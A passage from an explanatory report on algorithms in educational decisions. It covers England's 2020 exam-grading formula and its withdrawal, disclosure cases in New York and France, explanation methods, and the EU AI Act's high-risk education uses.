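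Without such a test, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that people accept a system, since they may not know it exists, like the students at Centennial College. When people know about a system and believe it has harmed them, expressing its results as numbers may do little to prevent objections, as the protests over England's 2020 grades showed.

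## Why did England's 2020 exam grading algorithm lose public trust?

In March 2020 the government cancelled A-levels, the exams most university applicants in England take at 18, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, designed a formula to produce grades instead. Pupils received these grades on 13 August, and Ofqual abandoned them four days later. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a 319-page report published on results day, explains the formula in enough detail to trace how a single grade was calculated.

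The formula began with the education secretary's instruction to Ofqual on 31 March to keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Ofqual asked schools to state the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. It wanted the ranking because research suggested that teachers compare pupils better than they predict grades. In past studies, about half of teachers' predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Ofqual also had each school's past results and the pupils' earlier results, which for A-level pupils were their GCSE exams, taken at 16.

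### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

For each school and subject, the formula predicted what share of the class should get a given grade or better:

predicted share = C + r(q − p)

C is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade over the previous three years. The next two terms, q and p, are the shares expected to reach it in this year's class and among the school's past pupils, based on national records of how pupils with different GCSE results did at A-level. If this year's pupils have better GCSEs than their predecessors, q is larger than p and the class gets more high grades. The last term, r, is the fraction of pupils with matched GCSE records, either in this year's class or among past pupils, whichever is lower. If the exam boards can match nobody, the class gets the same share of each grade as the school's past pupils.

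Take a class of 20 at a school where 10% of past pupils got an A*, the top grade. GCSE results suggest 15% for this year's class and 12% for the earlier ones, and the boards have matched 90% of pupils:

10% + 0.9 × (15% − 12%) = 12.7%

That is 2.54 pupils. The procedure gave the third-ranked pupil an A* if the class was due at least 2.5 A*s, so she just qualified.

A later step could still lower a pupil's grade. The boards placed pupils in rank order on a scale of invented marks, where an A* started at 600. The top three in this class would have 680, 641 and 602. The boards then moved the A* boundary for the whole country to bring national results close to Ofqual's prediction. If the boundary rose to 605, the third pupil would drop to an A because of results at other schools.

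The teacher's grades play no part in this calculation. For a class of this size, a teacher who predicted ten A*s and one who predicted none would have got the same three, as long as they ranked the pupils in the same order. A pupil's work during the course mattered only if it had affected her place in that order, and she could move up only if somebody else moved down. If all 20 pupils had worked much harder than earlier classes, the class would still have got three A*s.

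Pupils who stood out from their school's past results did worst under the algorithm. Suppose a school has had no A* in a subject for three years, and this year's class of 20 resembles the earlier ones except for one girl whose GCSEs put her in the top tenth nationally. In the subject Ofqual used as an illustration, 36% of pupils like her got an A*. Her presence raises the class's predicted share of A*s by about 1.6 percentage points, or a third of a pupil. The algorithm required at least half a pupil to give the top-ranked pupil an A*, so she gets an A at best unless the national grade boundary moves in her favour. An A was a reasonable guess for her, since most pupils with her record did not get an A*. But if 100 schools each had one such pupil, about 36 of those pupils would have earned an A* in an exam, and the algorithm would have given it to none.

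Fast-improving schools had a similar complaint. Ofqual had considered projecting schools' trends forward but found them too unreliable. Only 0.8% of schools had GCSE results that beat the national change in both 2015 and 2016.

The formula also assigned failing grades based on a school's past results. In Ofqual's example, 4 of a school's 89 past pupils had failed, so the pupil ranked last in the 2020 class of 35 failed too. Across the country, teachers' grades would have failed 0.3% of A-level entries, while the calculated grades failed 1.8%, or roughly 11,000 more entries. The failure rate in 2019 was 2.5%, so teachers had almost certainly passed some pupils who would have failed an exam, but those pupils would have failed because of their own answers rather than their school's past results and their class rank.

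### Small classes

Past results are of little use for predicting the grades of a class of three, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by taking the harmonic mean of the school's 2020 entry and its total entry over the previous three years. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the smaller of two numbers. If the result was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the formula. In between, it blended the two. For a class whose size had stayed the same, this meant teachers' grades for up to three pupils, a blend for four to nine, and the formula alone for ten or more.

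Since teachers had been generous, pupils in small classes gained:

| Subject | Schools where teachers' grades stood | Change since 2019 in grades at A or A* (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 70% | +13.3 |
| Music | 69% | +16.5 |
| Mathematics | 9% | +0.8 |
| Psychology | 8% | +0.5 |

Ofqual had expected some of this. Its simulations, which assumed that teachers would over-predict 30% of grades, put German 5 points above the national prediction for A and A*. The actual gap among pupils with matched records was almost 16 points. Ofqual could have marked larger classes down to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to their pupils. Those pupils still had to compete for university places with others whose grades were not set by the formula.

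The figures by type of school caused the most anger:

| Type of school | A or A* in 2019 | Calculated grades in 2020 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

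Small classes probably explain much of the difference between independent schools and colleges, because independent schools tend to have them and colleges don't. However, Ofqual did not publish class sizes by type of school, and the pupils at each type may also have changed. Independent schools differed less from comprehensives than it appears, since the share of top grades grew by about a tenth at both. At colleges, it hardly grew.

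### Lowered grades and the equality analysis

The formula left 59% of teachers' A-level grades unchanged, raised 2% and lowered 39%, or about 281,000. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 25,000 fell by two or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a one-grade drop could still make a student miss a university offer that required three As. UCAS, the university admissions service, said that about 15,000 applicants had lost their first-choice place on the calculated grades.

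Whether the formula was biased against poorer pupils depends on which grades are compared. Tes' *'No bias' in grading, Ofqual says* (2020) reports that the share of grades at C or above was 10.4 percentage points lower than teachers had proposed for poorer pupils and 8.3 points lower for better-off pupils. At A and A*, however, better-off pupils lost more, according to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020). Schools Week's *Poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) quotes Ofqual's explanation for the larger drop among poorer pupils, which was that better-off pupils usually get higher grades, so teachers had less room to be over-generous to them.

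Ofqual preferred to compare the calculated grades with real exam results. By that comparison, poorer pupils had not fallen further behind. The gap between the best-off and poorest thirds of pupils at grade C or above narrowed from 7.6 percentage points in 2019 to 6.4 in the calculated grades. Among pupils in the top third by GCSE results, the poorest group's share of grades at A or A* rose from 44.8% to 48.6%, about the same increase as for the best-off group.

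Teachers' grades would have narrowed the gap further, to about 4 points. Critics could therefore say that the formula left poorer pupils worse off than teachers' grades would have, while Ofqual could say that it left them no worse off than exams had. A formula that reproduces each school's past results will also tend to reproduce past gaps between groups, so its design almost guaranteed Ofqual's finding. The finding could not show whether the right pupils within each group had received the high grades. The analysis also left out mathematics, the most popular A-level, because its syllabus had changed too recently.

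### How accurate was it?

Ofqual tested the formula by using it to predict the 2019 results. After excluding schools with fewer than ten entrants, it found that the formula put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. The proportion of grades predicted exactly varied by subject, over a range that Ofqual considered similar to the reliability of ordinary marking. Ordinary marking is less reliable than most people assume. In an earlier study, Ofqual had estimated that pupils' chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would give was about 96% in mathematics but only 52% in combined English language and literature.

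The test on 2019 data had a serious weakness because it used what were, in effect, perfect rankings. Schools had not ranked their pupils that year, so Ofqual used the order in which the pupils had actually finished. The 2020 rankings came from teachers working from home, who sometimes had to merge several classes into one list, and some class teachers told Ofqual that they never saw the final version. The formula was therefore probably less accurate in 2020 than the test suggested, and nobody could measure by how much because there were no exam results to compare with.

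A pupil can also dispute a marking error by asking for another examiner to read her script. In 2020 there was no script, and an incorrect ranking looked the same as a correct one.

### What people could check before results day

Ofqual consulted on its principles and received more than 12,500 responses to its first consultation. Of those who answered a question about its aims, 89% supported them. One aim was a method that was transparent and easy to explain, but after the consultation Ofqual said this ranked below the others. To protect teachers from pressure, it also told schools not to reveal grades or rankings to pupils before the results came out.

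Before results day, Ofqual released conclusions that readers could not check. *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12* (2020), from the higher education think tank HEPI, complained that one set of percentages Ofqual had shown at an online event in July matched no earlier results its author could find. A week before results day, Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) reported that teachers' grades had been too optimistic in some schools and that early analysis showed no wider gap between groups of pupils. Ofqual published the full method and the data on the morning when pupils opened their results, too late for anyone to find a fault and fix it.

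In the spring, the Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual independent experts to examine the model. It withdrew the offer over a confidentiality agreement that it said would have stopped them from discussing the model in public for years. The society said Ofqual would not negotiate and took 55 days to reply. Ofqual replied that the agreement protected confidential material and was not meant to prevent general comment. Outside statisticians might well have questioned Ofqual about the perfect rankings in its test or the advantage to small classes, but they could not have removed the main constraint, the minister's direction to hold grades near their usual level.

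In Research Live's *Statistics regulator to review exam results models* (2020), Sharon Witherspoon, a vice-president of the Royal Statistical Society, blamed the lack of transparency for distressing thousands of students and threatening public trust in statistics.

### Appeals, protests and withdrawal

Pupils could not appeal for themselves. A school could appeal for them if the exam boards had used the wrong data or made an administrative mistake. It could also appeal if it could show that its past results were a poor guide to the 2020 class, for example because it had changed from single-sex to mixed. Nobody could appeal on the grounds that a teacher had misjudged a pupil's rank. A pupil with outstanding GCSEs at a school with no past A*s would have had to rely on the school to argue that its own record should not count.

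Scotland's exam authority had lowered about a quarter of teachers' grades, and on 11 August the Scottish government restored them. The next day, hours before the English results, ministers in London promised that pupils could appeal using a mock exam result if it was better than their calculated grade. On 15 August Ofqual published eight conditions for a valid mock, then suspended the policy later that day. Pupils demonstrated in London that weekend, some with an obscene chant about the algorithm.

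Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* concedes that the calculated grades "did not command public confidence". On 17 August Ofqual told exam boards to give each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The same rule applied to GCSE results three days later. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned on 25 August.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics, reviewed the models used in all four UK nations, but not individual results or ministers' choice of policy. Its report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), found that the exam regulators had acted in good faith on a task that was always going to be very hard. It also found that they had been too confident that a model could give every individual the right grade while holding national standards steady. They had not explained the uncertainty well enough,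 published full details in advance or had the method examined by a wide enough range of experts.

Many of these were failures of communication and scrutiny, and the review proposed ways to improve both. Earlier publication would have let schools and statisticians find the anomalies while Ofqual could still act. But it would not have changed the number of A*s in the class of 20, and some pupils would probably have objected just as strongly even if they had understood the formula since May.

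### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

Ofqual was right that teachers' grades were inflated. Those grades would have raised the share of A-level entries at A or A* from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%, a much larger rise than normal. Under the algorithm, the share was 27.6%.

Teachers could inflate grades without being dishonest. Nearly all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted what a pupil could do on a good day. If ten pupils each have a 60% chance of a B, a teacher who gives all ten a B has made the best guess for each pupil, but about four of them would have missed it in an exam. No teacher wants to choose which four to mark down, because exam results depend partly on luck.

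The stronger argument for adjustment is fairness between schools. Some schools had used their past results to hold down their teachers' grades before submitting them, and others had not. When teachers' grades replaced the algorithm's, pupils at the more restrained schools lost out because their teachers had followed the spirit of the instructions. Adjustment also affects fairness between year groups, because pupils from 2019 and 2021 would compete with the class of 2020 for courses and jobs.

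Teachers may also be biased. The research Ofqual reviewed found that they over-predict grades more for disadvantaged pupils in general, but less for disadvantaged pupils who do well. These effects were mostly small and varied by subject. The formula would not have removed such bias from the rankings, because Ofqual deliberately kept each school's order unchanged. *Poorer pupils not disadvantaged by exam outcomes* (Education Business, 2020) reports that Ofqual later found the calculated grades fitted earlier patterns between groups slightly better than the final grades did.

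In 2021 the government cancelled exams again and let teachers set the grades without a formula. The Royal Statistical Society warned in *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021) that this put quality control at risk. That summer about 70% of A-level grades at independent schools were A or A*, compared with 39% at comprehensives. This gap was much wider than the one in the calculated grades that had caused such anger in 2020.

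These arguments justify some adjustment, but not this one in every case. Ofqual could have used the formula only to check each school's grades as a whole, and asked schools with implausible grades to explain or revise them, though it had only about two months between receiving the grades and issuing results. It could also have let pupils appeal with evidence of their own work. Either choice would have meant accepting more grade inflation than the minister wanted.

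### Ireland and the International Baccalaureate

Ireland also cancelled its school-leaving exams and planned to adjust teachers' estimates partly by each school's past results. After seeing what happened in England, the Irish government dropped schools' past results from the model. In the results released on 7 September, the adjustment had lowered about 17% of grades, less than half the proportion in England.

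Three weeks later the government announced that the code contained errors. The model used pupils' results from exams taken at about age 15 to estimate the ability of each class. It was supposed to count Irish, English, mathematics and each pupil's two best other subjects, but it counted the two worst of those other subjects instead. It also included a subject it should have ignored. The correction raised the grades of about 6,100 pupils, and nearly 8,000 whose grades were too high kept them. Pupils could not have discovered the errors from their own results. The contractor found the first error, and the government then paid an American testing company to check the code.

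Ireland kept its grading system after a technical failure, while England abandoned its own even though the code apparently worked as Ofqual intended. Ireland had lowered fewer grades, had dropped the most resented input, and only raised grades when correcting its mistakes. Any of these differences may have helped, but one comparison cannot separate their effects.

The International Baccalaureate, which offers a diploma in about 150 countries, had faced the same objection a month before England. It cancelled its exams and calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and data about each school's past. Average scores rose slightly, but thousands of people signed a petition after some pupils received far lower grades than their teachers had predicted. In August the organisation revised its method and raised some grades without lowering any. That month, Norway's data protection authority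 also gave notice that it intended to order corrections, partly because a school's history doesn't show what an individual pupil has achieved.

### What happened to the authority of numbers

Ofqual's formula had fixed rules and weights taken from data, which are supposed to protect a decision from challenge. If people accepted whatever a formula produced, they would have grumbled about the grades and then accepted them.

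Conditions in England were unusually good for resistance, however. Every pupil knew that her grade had been calculated, and most could soon learn what grade their teacher had proposed. Hundreds of thousands of families got the results on the same morning, with university places at stake, and Scotland's government had just been forced to back down. The students flagged by the Dutch grant rule, by contrast, were scattered and had no second score to compare with the first. England's example therefore shows that statistical authority can collapse quickly when people can see what they have lost, but it is much weaker evidence about systems whose effects are hard to see.

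The protesters used Ofqual's own tables as evidence and asked for a different set of grades from people who knew them, so they were not rejecting numbers as such. Surveys have similarly found that people call an algorithm impartial and still want a person to decide. The loss of trust may have spread further than the formula's faults justified. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* (2021) records a concern that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash.

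England's exam boards use statistical predictions every year, but this rarely leads to street protests. Before they set the mark needed for each grade, they estimate from pupils' earlier results how many should reach it nationally, much as they did in the last step of the 2020 formula. The lack of protest may be because few people know the rule exists, or because people will accept a statistical rule that moves the grade boundaries for everybody, provided that each pupil's position depends on work she has done and an examiner has read.

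## What can be disclosed about a system, and does disclosure help?

The effect of disclosure depends on what an organisation reveals, to whom and when. Ofqual published its long report on its grading formula too late for statisticians to get anything changed, and even an earlier report would have been little use to a pupil who thought her own grade was wrong.

| What the owner reveals | What it can show | Who can use it most |
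|---|---|---|
| That a system exists | Whether a formula played any part in a decision | Families, journalists |
| Its purpose and owner | Whom to ask, and whether a score has drifted into a new use | Families, schools |
| Its rules and data | Whether the criteria make sense and the records suit them | Schools, journalists, statisticians |
| Its code | Whether the program follows the stated rules | Programmers, statisticians |
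| Its error rates by group | Who bears the mistakes | Journalists, statisticians |
| The reasons for one result | Whether a wrong record or an odd criterion decided it | Families, schools |

A public register covers the top two rows with little effort. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020 that describe some of the algorithms each city uses and say whom to contact. An entry like that would have told Centennial College's students that they had been given a colour. A register only works if agencies disclose the systems they use. New York City set up a task force in 2018 to recommend how to review the city's automated systems, but after 18 months its members had not seen any of them, according to the computer scientist Amélie Marian (*Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing*).

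Disclosing a system's rules reveals different faults than disclosing its code. The official description of Ireland's 2020 grading model stated the intended method correctly, so reading it would not have revealed that the program counted the wrong subjects.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that an owner can reveal how often a system is wrong, and for whom, without helping cheats or competitors. They would not treat a large disparity in error rates as proof of discrimination, but they would require the owner to explain it or disclose more. In Wisconsin, publishing the state's own 2021 figures could have started the debate two years sooner, though false alarm rates alone would have given only one side of it. Error rates also take time to measure. If a model scores 13-year-olds on their chance of graduating, its predictions can't be checked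 against outcomes for at least four years.

### New York opens its admissions tests

The longest trial of disclosure in education began in 1979, well before machine learning, when New York passed a "truth in testing" law after lobbying by consumer and civil-rights groups. Education Week (1990) described the law as the only one of its kind in the country. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*, requires a testing company to file the questions, the accepted answers and the rules for converting raw marks into scores within 30 days after releasing results. Test-takers can get the questions, their own answers and the key. The company must also keep a file of complaints about questions and any replies it sends, which anyone may ask to see. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT admissions test, responded by voluntarily offering the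 same access in every state, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Butting Heads With the Test Makers* (1981).

In October 1980, about 830,000 students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. One question showed two pyramids, one with a square base and one with a triangular base. All their triangular faces were the same size and shape. Students had to work out how many faces the new solid would have if a triangular face of one pyramid were placed exactly against a triangular face of the other. The test writers added five faces and four, subtracted the two that would be hidden, and got seven. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida, answered five. When he was told he was wrong, he built a model to prove his case, according to Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids*.

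He was right. Where the solids join, neighbouring triangles meet at about 109.5 degrees in the square pyramid and 70.5 degrees in the tetrahedron. Those angles add up to 180, so two pairs of faces merge into single flat surfaces, leaving five faces instead of seven. ETS changed almost 250,000 scores at a cost of $110,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*. Then Lawrence Denenberg, a Harvard graduate student, found an abstract reading of the question that gave eight. An ETS spokesman agreed that eight was also correct but said the company would not revise the scores again, because it wrote the test for general students, not mathematicians. Disclosure let two people prove an error in the answer key, but ETS still decided whether to change the scores.

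ETS could not easily have found the mistake alone. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, an ETS research report, examined the answers of nearly all 830,000 students and concluded that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue. A wrong official answer can usually be detected because the strongest candidates choose a different one. Here most of them presumably chose the official answer, seven. Somebody had to look at the question itself, and disclosure greatly increased the number of people who could.

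In May 1982, an SAT question asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the small circle's centre travels around a path with four times its own radius, but the intended answer was three and four was not among the options. Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982) reports that three New York students, working separately, proved the error, the fourth found in the SAT within two years. Most scores stayed the same, and some changed by up to 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. In 2003, a teacher's challenge to a PSAT writing question led to higher scores for almost 500,000 students (Li, *PSAT scores raised to fix error*, 2003).

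In *Tempting the Medicine Freaks*, the journalist David Owen (1985) treated a test's questions and answer key as its subjective part. Reading a test paper exposes faults in these, but it can't show whether scores predict college work equally well for rich and poor students. That takes data on how the students later did in college, which is why the New York law also required companies to submit their studies of validity and fairness.

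### How parents decoded a lottery

New York City's school match became much more of a lottery in 2021, after the pandemic left many schools without the test scores and grades they had used to select pupils. Each child's placement now depended heavily on a single random number. When parents asked to see the numbers, the city's education department told them that they were "truly random" but were long strings of digits and letters that families could not understand.

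A parents' group responded with a campaign of requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the department relented. Parents received a string of 32 characters with no explanation. Marian, who worked with the parents, recognised it as a hexadecimal number, which is written in base 16 using the digits 0 to 9 and then the letters a to f. She still had to find out whether a low number was good. In an anonymous survey, parents gave the first two characters of their child's number, the school that made an offer, and the schools they had ranked higher. The results showed that the city sorted the strings from left to right, lowest first. The first two characters have 256 possible values, and 3 × 16 + 10 = 58 of them are lower than 3a, so about 23% of children have a better number than a child whose number begins with 3a.

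The same answers gave rough cutoffs. If a school admitted a child with 5c, its cutoff was no stricter than 5c, and if it refused a child with 71 who wanted a place, its cutoff was no looser than 71. Only 9% of families in the 2023 survey had low incomes, compared with about 72% of applicants, but using bounds limits the effect of this skew, because one accepted child sets a bound whatever the family's income. The skew mattered more for which schools were covered, since each survey reached only about a quarter of the city's high schools.

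Several of the findings would have surprised applicants:

- Beacon High School, one of the most popular, asked for essays. A perfect essay score was not enough without a lottery number in roughly the best two fifths. Another school gave every essay full marks, so the lottery did the choosing.
- At a third school, continuing pupils and places reserved for low-income children left almost nothing for anyone else. Hundreds of children with next to no chance wrote essays for it, and teachers marked them.
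- The city had promised to draw new numbers for waiting lists. For some schools it had not, as it confirmed in July 2022, so children with a bad number lost twice.

By the 2023 round, the city showed all applicants their numbers before the deadline and published clearer figures on applicants, seats and waiting-list offers, but it still withheld the cutoffs. It had refused an earlier request for them, saying that nobody had compiled them. This worried Marian more than secrecy would have, because checking a match for errors should produce the cutoffs.

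It is unclear whether this helped anyone get a school. In the 2023 survey, 1.5% of pupils had no match, compared with 7% across the city in each of the two previous years. The surveyed families may have used the earlier cutoffs to choose better, or they may have been families that plan well anyway. Marian warns that information posted online in English tends to reach people who were already well placed. She has strong evidence that outsiders can expose a hidden procedure, but much weaker evidence that exposing it makes admissions fairer.

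### Parcoursup's two sets of rules

Parents in New York had to reconstruct the central procedure. The French government published its own, but other parts of the process were secret. Since 2018, students in France have applied for higher education through a national platform called Parcoursup. When a course has more applicants than places, a university committee ranks them. The platform adjusts each ranking to meet quotas, such as one for students on grants, and sends out offers in that order.

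The government released the code for the national part in May 2018, and a programmer can trace in it how a quota moves a student up a list. But a student can't learn from it why a law faculty ranked her 900th rather than 300th, because the university produced that ranking. Some committees used a spreadsheet that weighted grades to produce a first ranking. In February 2020 France's national auditors reported that some courses took account of the school an applicant came from, which nobody could have learned from the national code.

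The students' union UNEF asked universities for their ranking formulas. In 2019, a court in Guadeloupe ordered the University of the Antilles to release its formula, but France's highest administrative court reversed the order, holding that only applicants could ask, and only about their own cases. The dispute reached the Constitutional Council, which ruled on 3 April 2020 that the law could protect the committees' deliberations but went too far in denying everyone except applicants any information after a round had ended. Each institution must therefore publish a report after every round on the criteria it used and, where relevant, how far it relied on an algorithm, but it does not have to publish the formula.

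Applicants could see more by 2026 than in 2018, because course pages now give the percentage weight of broad categories, such as school results and motivation, before students apply. That helps families decide whether a course is worth a try. The pages don't show how much mathematics counts against history, or how a committee treats schools that mark harshly, so a statistician still can't reproduce a ranking or test it for bias. The argument for confidentiality is that academics need to speak freely about applicants' files. That is a fair reason to keep their discussions private, but it gives little support for withholding weights entered in a spreadsheet before anyone opened a file.

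### Reasons for one result

Families usually want the information in the last row of the table. For a small formula, the reasons are exact, though there may be several. Any one of three changes would have kept Dana, the invented pupil in the dropout example, from being flagged: staying at the same school, missing five fewer days, or having a grade average of 2.4 instead of 2.0. All three explanations are true, and the district chooses which to give her.

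The choice of explanation method also matters with a neural network. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict who would pass five online courses run by a Swiss university, using records of how students watched videos and attempted quizzes. They applied five popular explanation methods to the same predictions for 500 students. LIME makes small changes to a student's data, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Two versions of SHAP swap combinations of inputs in and out to estimate how much each input contributed. DiCE searches for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and CEM searches for what must be absent for the prediction to stand.

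The methods often disagreed. For one course, LIME put nearly all the weight on a few habits in the second half, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. Swamy and colleagues plotted the explanations for all five courses and found that they clustered by method rather than by course. The reasons a student would hear therefore depended more on the software than on the course she was taking. One adviser might tell her that she had replayed too few videos in week eight, while another, using a different tool, might point to her behaviour in the first week.

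Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. The input that would change the result can differ from the one that contributed most to it, as it does for Dana. The comparison also ignored whether an input raised or lowered the chance of passing. But the researchers also checked the methods against the known order in which one course taught its topics. Students needed the material from week four to do well in week five, and the three methods tested each detected part of that link. For week nine, LIME missed the earlier weeks that mattered. A college that gives students machine-generated reasons should at least say which method produced them and check whether a second method gives similar reasons.

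Accurate reasons may still fail to reassure people. In a 2016 experiment, Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 people on an online course whose classmates graded their essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades for harsh or careless markers. At random, some learners saw only their final grade, some also read a short account of the adjustment, and some saw the original grades from their classmates as well. They then answered questions that gave a trust score from 0 to 6:

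| | Grade only | With the procedure explained | With the procedure and the original grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade clearly lower than the learner expected | 3.02 | 3.72 | 2.77 |
| Grade not clearly lower than expected | 4.18 | 3.70 | 3.89 |

When learners saw only a grade, disappointed learners trusted the system less than the others did. A short explanation removed this difference, but extra detail brought it back. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a moderate amount of transparency.

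The result is well known but comes from a small sample. Only 30 learners saw the full detail, and only some of them were disappointed. The gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners also closed partly because the satisfied ones trusted the system less. More importantly, trust is a poor target. Learners who got the short explanation read that the procedure corrected for bias, which is partly reassurance, while those who got the full version could see the grades their classmates had actually given them. Some may have trusted the system less because they now had good reason to. An exam board that disclosed only as much as reassured people most would protect its reputation and might keep its mistakes hidden.

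Specific reasons nearly removed the preference for human decision-makers in Henning and Langenbach's German experiment, so they don't always backfire. Neither study tested whether people got better at spotting a wrong decision, which matters more to someone who has received one.

### Gaming, security and privacy

Owners most often defend secrecy by saying that people would game an open system. Cofone and Strandburg limit "gaming" to behaviour that wins someone a result she does not deserve. By that definition, a candidate who pads an essay because longer essays score higher is gaming the system, but a pupil who comes to school more often because absence raises her risk score is not, since better attendance is what everyone hoped for. Effort can't improve a lottery number, but in 2022 New York's portal had a flaw that gave a child a new number if her parents cancelled the application and started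 again. Showing parents the numbers made that loophole worth using, but also led parents to notice and report it.

Secrecy also produces wasteful strategies. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants, reports in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* that colleges rarely explain how they detect essays written by AI, so applicants study the prose style of chatbots to avoid it. McLean (2026), in *Should elite colleges share academic cutoffs for admissions?*, reports that none of the eight Ivy League universities publishes minimum academic requirements. A faculty committee at Yale complained that this left applicants "scrambling to second-guess what the university wants". This guessing is presumably easier for families who can pay for advice.

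Disclosure can also do harm when people use the information honestly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Information*, Naghizadeh and Wang (2026) modelled a school lottery in which children either know or don't know their lottery numbers when they apply. Suppose Ann slightly prefers a popular school and Ben badly wants it. If nobody knows the numbers, Ann may play safe and apply elsewhere. If she learns that her number is excellent, she applies, gains a little and takes a place that Ben would have valued more. Revealing the numbers sometimes raised and sometimes lowered both the share of children who got a place and the total value of the places to them. The proofs cover only the case where each child lists one school, but simulations suggest that the same can happen with longer lists. These results are a reason to measure the effects of disclosure in a real city, but they do not show that it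 has made New York's children worse off.

A disclosed score may also change the behaviour of the person it describes. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who saw incorrect algorithmic scores of themselves shifted their behaviour towards those scores. The experiment was not done in a school, but it suggests telling Dana which absences to fix before telling her that she is a 31% risk.

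A more concrete drawback of disclosure is that it can weaken exam security. Walsh (1990) reported in *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* that the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, and other testing bodies sued in 1990 for permission to give some exams in New York without disclosing them. The law now requires disclosure of only some exams. If the SAT has seven or more regular sittings in a year, the College Board must release the exams from four of them, while only one medical school admission test has to be released every four years. Companies must say in advance which sittings they will disclose, so a student who picks another date gives up the chance to do what Lowen did.

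Privacy also limits what can be disclosed. Marian needed other families' results to work out the cutoffs, and protected their privacy by asking for only two characters of each number. Error rates by group can identify a child if a school has only three pupils from that group. To avoid this, the system's owner can combine data from several schools or years, or let an outside auditor see the records and publish only the totals.

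### The legal risk of an explicit formula

A published formula gives a court something definite to strike down. On the same day in June 2003, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about admissions at the University of Michigan. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* it rejected the undergraduate scheme, which gave minority applicants 20 points. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* it upheld, by five votes to four, the law school's practice of treating race as one factor among many, with no fixed weight, when staff read each file. The majority distinguished the two because a reader can consider what race meant in an applicant's life, whereas the undergraduate scheme added the points automatically. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Gratz*, objected to a rule under which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball".

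For the next twenty years, American universities that wanted to consider race had a legal reason to avoid writing down how much it counted, though people could still infer something about it from the results. In his dissent in *Grutter*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist compared each minority group's share of the law school's applicants with its share of the offers, and argued that the two tracked each other too closely to be an accident.

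The Supreme Court removed most of that incentive in June 2023, when it ruled against the race-conscious admissions of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Kizilcec and Lee, writing before the ruling, classed the direct use of race in admissions as unequal treatment except within a holistic review of each applicant. The ruling ended that exception, although a university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her, if it bears on her character or abilities. A vague process no longer makes the use of race lawful, though it can still make that use hard to prove. A university that publishes a formula without race is safer on this point than Michigan was, but rejected applicants can still ask why it chose each weight.

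The Harvard case also showed how much can remain in dispute after very full disclosure. The lawsuit forced the university to give economists on both sides six years of applicants' records. They disagreed about whether Harvard had penalised Asian American applicants, and much of the disagreement was about one input, a "personal rating" that staff gave for qualities such as likeability and courage. Harvard's expert included the rating in his model as a legitimate measure and found no significant penalty. The plaintiffs' expert left it out because he thought it was biased, and found a significant penalty. Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings on average, but the economists could not tell from the records whether those ratings were deserved.

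## What does the law require schools, colleges and vendors to explain?

A lawsuit made Harvard open its admissions records, but most rejected applicants never sue and learn only what the law entitles them to ask for. Suppose Marta applies for a nursing degree and a vendor's model scores her application 41 out of 100. An admissions officer approves a list of 400 rejections in two hours, or 18 seconds each, and Marta gets a letter that doesn't mention the model. What she can find out depends on the country, the type of college, and whether an 18-second review counts as a human decision. It also depends on the date, because as of December 2026 several of the relevant laws have been passed but do not apply yet.

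### What the EU counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". The Act's list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, has four educational uses:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the result steers their teaching
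- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can enter
- watching for prohibited behaviour during tests

Marta's score falls under admissions. The same category includes systems that assign children to public schools by address and tools that assess scholarship eligibility, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of worked examples. Software that proposes grades is high-risk if the work counts towards a final mark. Adding a person to the process does not take a system off the list. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement cannot change what a system is intended to do.

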